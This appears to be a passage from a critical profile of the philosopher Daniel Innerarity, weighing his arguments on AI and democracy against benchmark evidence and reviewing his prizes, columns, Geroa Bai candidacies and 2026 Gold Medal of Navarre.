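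He also objects that people do not come to politics with fully formed preferences. They change their minds when they hear other people's reasons, and some discover what they want only while debating. A system trained on past behaviour tends to predict that people will keep behaving the same way, so it is least useful when they want to change. Even a perfect record of each person's wishes would not determine how to combine them when they conflict.

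This is a convincing case against governing by inferring what citizens want from their digital traces, but it leaves out a more likely alternative. An AI system could ask citizens what they want, present the best arguments on each side, and record their considered answers. It would then rely on explicit statements and give people a chance to reflect. Innerarity could still reply that citizens need to argue with one another and that somebody has to answer for the final decision. That reply would depend on his argument about authorisation, and his criticism of digital traces would add little support.

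When the political scientist Ana Sofía Cardenal interviewed him for UOC, she asked whether he was anticipating things that had not happened yet. He admitted that a democracy of recommendations is still rather utopian, though he suspects that some powerful people in technology dream of it. By contrast, he called algorithmic governance "unstoppable", an odd word for a critic of technological determinism who had told UNESCO's readers that treating AI's progress as inevitable leads to complacency.

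### Common sense

Cardenal also asked Innerarity for the main difference between human and artificial intelligence. He named common sense, which he described as the ability to grasp the context of a situation and fill in missing information. He said machines lack it and need everything spelled out.

The claim that AI lacks common sense is separate from the claim that it cannot settle what a society should want. The first is about present abilities, so test results can be evidence against it. Even a machine with perfect common sense would have no right to decide whether a country should put lower taxes ahead of better hospitals, and a machine without common sense could still give useful advice on the effects of each choice.

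For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, some with images, and gave them to 18 models. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

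The high single-try scores are hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim that machines have no common sense. Kelly and colleagues also designed the exam to find weak spots, selecting questions that a leading model would surprise people by failing. But the exam consists of short questions with definite answers, and many of the mistakes are errors of perception. It does not measure whether a model can judge an awkward human situation from incomplete information, which is closer to what Innerarity means by common sense.

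The drop in consistency supports a better argument than the one Innerarity made. He could say that machines often show common sense but that officials cannot yet count on it. This claim is more modest, and it may not stay true for long. Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). But the drop still matters because public administration consists of repeated decisions. A benefits office that judged a million applications with 97% accuracy would get 30,000 wrong, and two families in nearly the same position might receive different answers.

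His own example comes from the Netherlands, where an algorithm treated mistakes by migrants with poor Dutch as fraud and the system refused them benefits. He told Cardenal that a human would have understood at once. He probably means the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which human officials also pursued the families for years and courts long upheld the harsh rules. The case is good evidence of what happens when nobody takes responsibility for a decision, but it gives little reason to trust human common sense.

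In a lecture in Chile in early 2024 for ECLAC, the United Nations economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, he had distinguished more carefully between decisions for machines and decisions for people. He said that a machine can decide when there are plenty of data, clear inputs and outputs, binary solutions and a stable context, and that people have to decide when these are missing. Current models can handle many problems that don't meet these conditions, such as drafting a reply to a confused letter. His distinction is still a reasonable rule for who should have the final word, but it no longer describes what machines can do.

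### Can AI weaken a democracy that it cannot replace?

In the same lecture Innerarity said he did not think new technologies would ruin democracy: "This is going to end well." He told Cardenal that people suffer from "digital hysteria", with inflated hopes and exaggerated fears, and compared his book to an anti-anxiety drug.

Innerarity's 2023 argument does not justify this optimism. It shows at most that AI would be a bad substitute for democratic politics, and bad substitutes are sometimes adopted anyway. A government can also wreck democracy by using AI to watch its opponents or flood a campaign with lies, even if the AI exercises no political judgement. In the article's abstract, Innerarity treats AI "taking charge of or wrecking democracy" as a single possibility, though the two are different, and calls the fear of a take-over exaggerated.

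A contributor to a volume published by the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS, 2026) describes a danger of this kind. The contributor argues that an AI dictatorship would need only an alliance of super-rich companies with super-powerful states, not superintelligence, because AI combines surveillance with business models that work on a global scale. The contributor cites Habermas, the subject of Innerarity's early book, who saw a creeping takeover of power in the United States under Donald Trump's second presidency. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, likewise told Ortega (2026), in *La IA pone en riesgo las democracias tal y como las conocemos*, that AI puts democracies as we know them at risk. Both views are compatible with the claim that machines cannot do politics well, but they contradict the reassurance that Innerarity draws from it.

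He does not always offer that reassurance. The UNESCO paper lists many ways AI can weaken public debate, and in an interview with Silverio (2025) he called technological accelerationism, the push to develop technology as fast as possible, a threat to the democratic tradition. The most consistent reading is that he fears what people will do with AI but does not fear that AI will turn out to be better than people at politics. He would be clearer if he distinguished between these two concerns in his public statements.

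The book was well received at first. According to America Reads Spanish's *Daniel Innerarity wins the Eugenio Trías essay prize*, the jury praised it for avoiding "catastrophic" positions. Urteaga's review commends its rigour but says that Innerarity raises more questions than he answers. Urteaga works at the same university as Innerarity and mostly summarises the chapters, so his review is weak evidence of the book's quality. Cardenal challenged Innerarity more, suggesting that deliberative democracy, in which citizens decide by exchanging reasons, might be a fiction. He agreed, but called it a useful one because it sets a limit to merely adding up interests, and admitted that he did not really know how to achieve it.

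Voters might also hand decisions over willingly. Those who care mainly about results may accept a system they cannot question as long as it seems to work, and an argument about the nature of political knowledge is unlikely to stop them. Innerarity sees this risk. He told Cardenal that there is tremendous pressure to judge governments by results alone, and that he had been surprised to meet well-educated democrats who were starting to find the Chinese model "not so bad after all". He wants academics to make a more attractive case for democratic procedures, but he thinks governments also have to deliver on matters such as climate change and inequality, or they will lose ground to people who would give up everything else for results.

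## Prizes, newspaper columns and public role

Innerarity has written for the general public for more than twenty years, and most of his prizes are for this writing. Ikerbasque gives the dates of the prizes up to 2019, and *Biografía de Daniel Innerarity* names the winning book for most of the book prizes.

| Year | Prize | Who grants it | Awarded for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Miguel de Unamuno Essay Prize | Bilbao city council | *La transformación de la política* |
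| 2003 | National Literature Prize (essay) | Spain's Ministry of Culture | *La transformación de la política* |
| 2004 | Espasa Essay Prize | The publisher Espasa | *La sociedad invisible* |
| 2008 | Eusko Ikaskuntza-Caja Laboral Prize | The Basque Studies Society and a cooperative bank | Career |
| 2011 | Prize of the Société Alpine de Philosophie | A French philosophical society | *Ética de la hospitalidad*, in French |
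| 2012 | Euskadi Essay Prize | Basque government | *La democracia del conocimiento* |
| 2013 | Príncipe de Viana Culture Prize | Government of Navarre | Career |
| 2019 | Euskadi Essay Prize | Basque government | *Política para perplejos* |
| 2022 | National Research Prize (humanities) | Spain's science ministry | Career |
| About 2025 | Eugenio Trías Essay Prize | The publisher Galaxia Gutenberg, with a university centre in Barcelona | *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* |
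| 2026 | Gold Medal of Navarre | Government of Navarre | Career |

### Prizes for books

An "essay" here is a book-length argument for general readers, so the juries judge the writing as well as the ideas. Innerarity won three of these prizes from 2002 to 2004. He was still not a full professor in 2007, so his reputation as a writer was ahead of his academic rank.

Some of the book prizes are better evidence of outside recognition than others. The juries of the National Literature Prize and the Euskadi prize choose among books already in print, while Espasa and Galaxia Gutenberg publish the books that win their prizes, so their awards also help to launch those books. Galaxia Gutenberg had published several of Innerarity's books before it gave him the Trías prize. America Reads Spanish reported that the jury praised the book for avoiding "catastrophic" positions, which is about its tone more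 than its arguments.

The French prize is the only one in the table from outside Spain. According to his biography, he won it, as the prize for the best philosophy book in French, for his general work on ethics rather than for one of his political books.

Short biographies of Innerarity sometimes misstate his prizes. A profile by Rebalance Mobility, a European research project, credits him with "the 2012 Euskadi Essay Prize in 2008". The writer probably combined the Euskadi prize of 2012 with the Eusko Ikaskuntza prize of 2008.

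### Honours for his career

The Eusko Ikaskuntza prize covers the humanities, culture, the arts and the social sciences. According to his biography, the Príncipe de Viana prize recognises the careers of people or organisations important to culture. Ikerbasque also lists the Eulalio Ferrer Prize for Humanities (2018), which his own biography omits.

The 2022 National Research Prize, awarded by the Spanish state, is the best evidence of his academic standing because it rewards research. Six of the eleven awards in the table came from institutions in the Basque Country and Navarre, where he has spent most of his career, so much of his recognition is regional.

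According to his biography, the French magazine *Le Nouvel Observateur* included him in a 2004 list of 25 great thinkers of the world, but this is harder to confirm than his other distinctions. The Université de Strasbourg's profile of him makes the claim in the same words, so one text probably copied the other or both copied a third. His first book in French translation seems to have come out in 2006, which makes the choice a little surprising, though the editors may have read him in Spanish. Until someone finds the issue, the claim should be attributed to Innerarity rather than to the magazine.

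### Columns and comments on the news

Innerarity writes regularly for the national newspaper *El País*, for *La Vanguardia* in Barcelona, and for the sister papers *El Correo* in Bilbao and *El Diario Vasco* in San Sebastián. His biography does not give a starting date for any of them. The Strasbourg profile, from 2013 or later, lists him as a regular contributor to *El País*, the two Basque papers and the magazine *Claves de Razón Práctica*. It omits *La Vanguardia*, so he probably started there later.

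In the articles he collected in *La libertad democrática*, one of Innerarity's methods is to take a dispute from the news, such as the one over pandemic restrictions, and ask what each side means by a word they both use. This can clarify a quarrel, but it can also make a political disagreement look like a mistake in reasoning. Someone on the Spanish right could reply that freedom as the absence of restrictions is a considered position with a long history, and that Innerarity has not refuted it by defining freedom differently. Innerarity himself says ideological choices are unavoidable, so he should accept that the choice between these definitions is one of them.

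He applied his ideas to technology in a public talk in Pamplona in October 2026. In Diario de Navarra's report, *Innerarity pide que las disciplinas cooperen para tener una "imagen completa"* (2026), he calls the division between sciences and humanities "diabolical" and thinks it is badly harming society. He may be punning on the Greek verb behind the word, which means "to throw apart". He wants the disciplines to cooperate so that people can have a "complete picture" of the technological world.

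The Dutch benefits case that he likes to cite shows why this is sensible. An engineer may know how a system flags a claim as suspicious, a lawyer what right of appeal the family has, and a social worker why someone with poor Dutch filled in the form wrongly. Any one of them alone could miss the injustice. But "complete picture" is an odd phrase for Innerarity, whose theory of complex democracy holds that nobody can see the whole. Cooperation between disciplines would at best give a fuller picture, and people would still have to decide what to do about the parts that nobody understands.

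A month later he made a similar complaint about simplified thinking to Alejos (2026), in *Daniel Innerarity, filósofo galardonado con la Medalla de Oro de Navarra*. He also said that change is possible. As a recent example, he said that the richest person in the world, presumably Elon Musk, had spent a fortune trying to influence elections in Texas and failed.

The example counters fatalism by showing that money does not always decide an election, though it doesn't show that money has little influence. The spending may have narrowed the result, and candidates elsewhere may have changed their positions to avoid becoming the next target. Musk also owns a large social network. Innerarity worried about the everyday effects of such platforms in his UNESCO paper, and the Texas result reveals little about those effects.

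### His candidacies

Innerarity has also stood for election. In November 2015, Spain's official gazette, BOE (2015), listed "Daniel Innerarity Grau" second, after Koldo Martínez, among the candidates for Congress of Geroa Bai, a Navarrese coalition that includes the Basque Nationalist Party (PNV).

Spanish parties fill their seats in list order, which voters cannot change, so Geroa Bai needed to win two of Navarre's five seats for Innerarity to be elected. It won none. Naiz's *Podemos-Ahal Dugu arrasa en Euskal Herria a costa de EH Bildu* (2015) attributes this to the rise of the left-wing party Podemos, which came second in Navarre and left its allies in the regional government, including Geroa Bai, without seats.

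Spain voted again in June 2016 after the parties failed to form a government. Geroa Bai's vote more than halved, from 30,642 to 14,289 (Naiz, 2016), and it again won no seat. Innerarity probably stood in that election too. Rebalance Mobility says that he ran several times for Geroa Bai in Spanish general elections and for the European Parliament without winning a seat, but it does not give the years of the general elections. The official list of candidates for 2016 would show whether he stood that year.

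He stood again after these defeats. In the European election of May 2019, he was fourth on the list of the Coalition for a Solidary Europe, an alliance of regional parties led by the PNV (BOE, 2019). The gazette gives a party for the three candidates above him and the one below, but none for him, which suggests that he stood as an independent. In the general election of 10 November 2019, he headed the Navarre list for Congress, according to the party's own candidate document (EAJ-PNV). Two of the four people below him had also been on the Geroa Bai list of 2015, so this was probably Geroa Bai's list under the name of the coalition's largest member.

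None of this disqualifies him as a commentator. He helped politics, as he had urged other academics to do, at first from a place on the list that gave him almost no chance of winning a seat. But readers of his columns on Basque self-government or the Spanish right might still want to know that he had been a candidate, even when the column and the candidacy were four years apart. His own biography lists his prizes and newspapers but none of his candidacies.

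His work at Globernance makes disclosure more important. The institute has advised the Basque government, and the PNV has led that government for most of its history. The institute's 2014 report on Basque sports teams, for example, dealt with a cause important to Basque nationalists. The report came before his first known candidacy, and there is no evidence that his politics affected the advice. But readers have good reason to look for a second opinion on an institute's advice when its director stands as a candidate for a party that leads the governments it advises.

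### The Gold Medal of Navarre

The government of Navarre granted Innerarity its Gold Medal by decree on 11 November 2026 (Europa Press, *El filósofo Daniel Innerarity recibirá la Medalla de Oro de Navarra*, 2026). The government cited his defence of a democracy for the twenty-first century (Hermosilla, *Daniel Innerarityri emango diote Nafarroako Urrezko Domina*, 2026) and his contribution to better processes of democratic government (EITB, *Daniel Innerarityk Nafarroako Urrezko Domina jaso du, demokraziari egindako ekarpenagatik*, 2026). The region's president, María Chivite, presented the medal in Pamplona on 3 December, the Day of Navarre.

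The medal is Navarre's highest award, and granting it is a political decision. Chivite, a Socialist, called Innerarity a point of reference for those who have the honour and responsibility of leading "progressive governments". Geroa Bai, his former coalition, joined her government in 2019 and again in 2023, so the medal could look like a favour from political friends. The Príncipe de Viana prize is harder to explain that way, because in 2013 Navarre was governed by the conservative UPN, which opposes Basque nationalism.

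In his speech, Innerarity defended institutions, saying that they exist to set up procedures, limits and counterweights so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage while in office. *El filósofo Innerarity destaca que las instituciones son contrapesos* (Arnedo, 2026) presents this as the main point of the speech. Innerarity also described democracy as "a regime of second chances", which Europa Press quoted in the headline of *Daniel Innerarity recoge la Medalla de Oro* (2026).

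These remarks came four days after a general election in Spain. On the day of the ceremony, EITB also reported that the conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox had begun to negotiate a government. Many in the audience probably thought of these parties when they heard about bad rulers. But the argument does not depend on who the bad rulers are, and a conservative who had spent years opposing a Socialist prime minister could have applauded it too.

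Innerarity's emphasis had changed since 2015, when he worried more about the weakness of politics. The two positions are compatible, since a government can be too weak to control financial markets and still strong enough to harm a minority. But they have conflicting implications for the design of institutions. A court or second chamber that can stop a bad government can also delay a good one, for instance on climate change, where Innerarity complains that democracies move too slowly.

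Counterweights also need people to operate them. A ruler who can appoint loyal judges or take over the electoral authority may remove the limits before they take effect, and there may be no second chance to apply them. Innerarity's argument is strongest for ordinary bad government, in which incompetent or short-sighted leaders lose office and their successors repair the damage. It depends on officials, judges and voters willing to resist when rulers set out to dismantle the institutions themselves.
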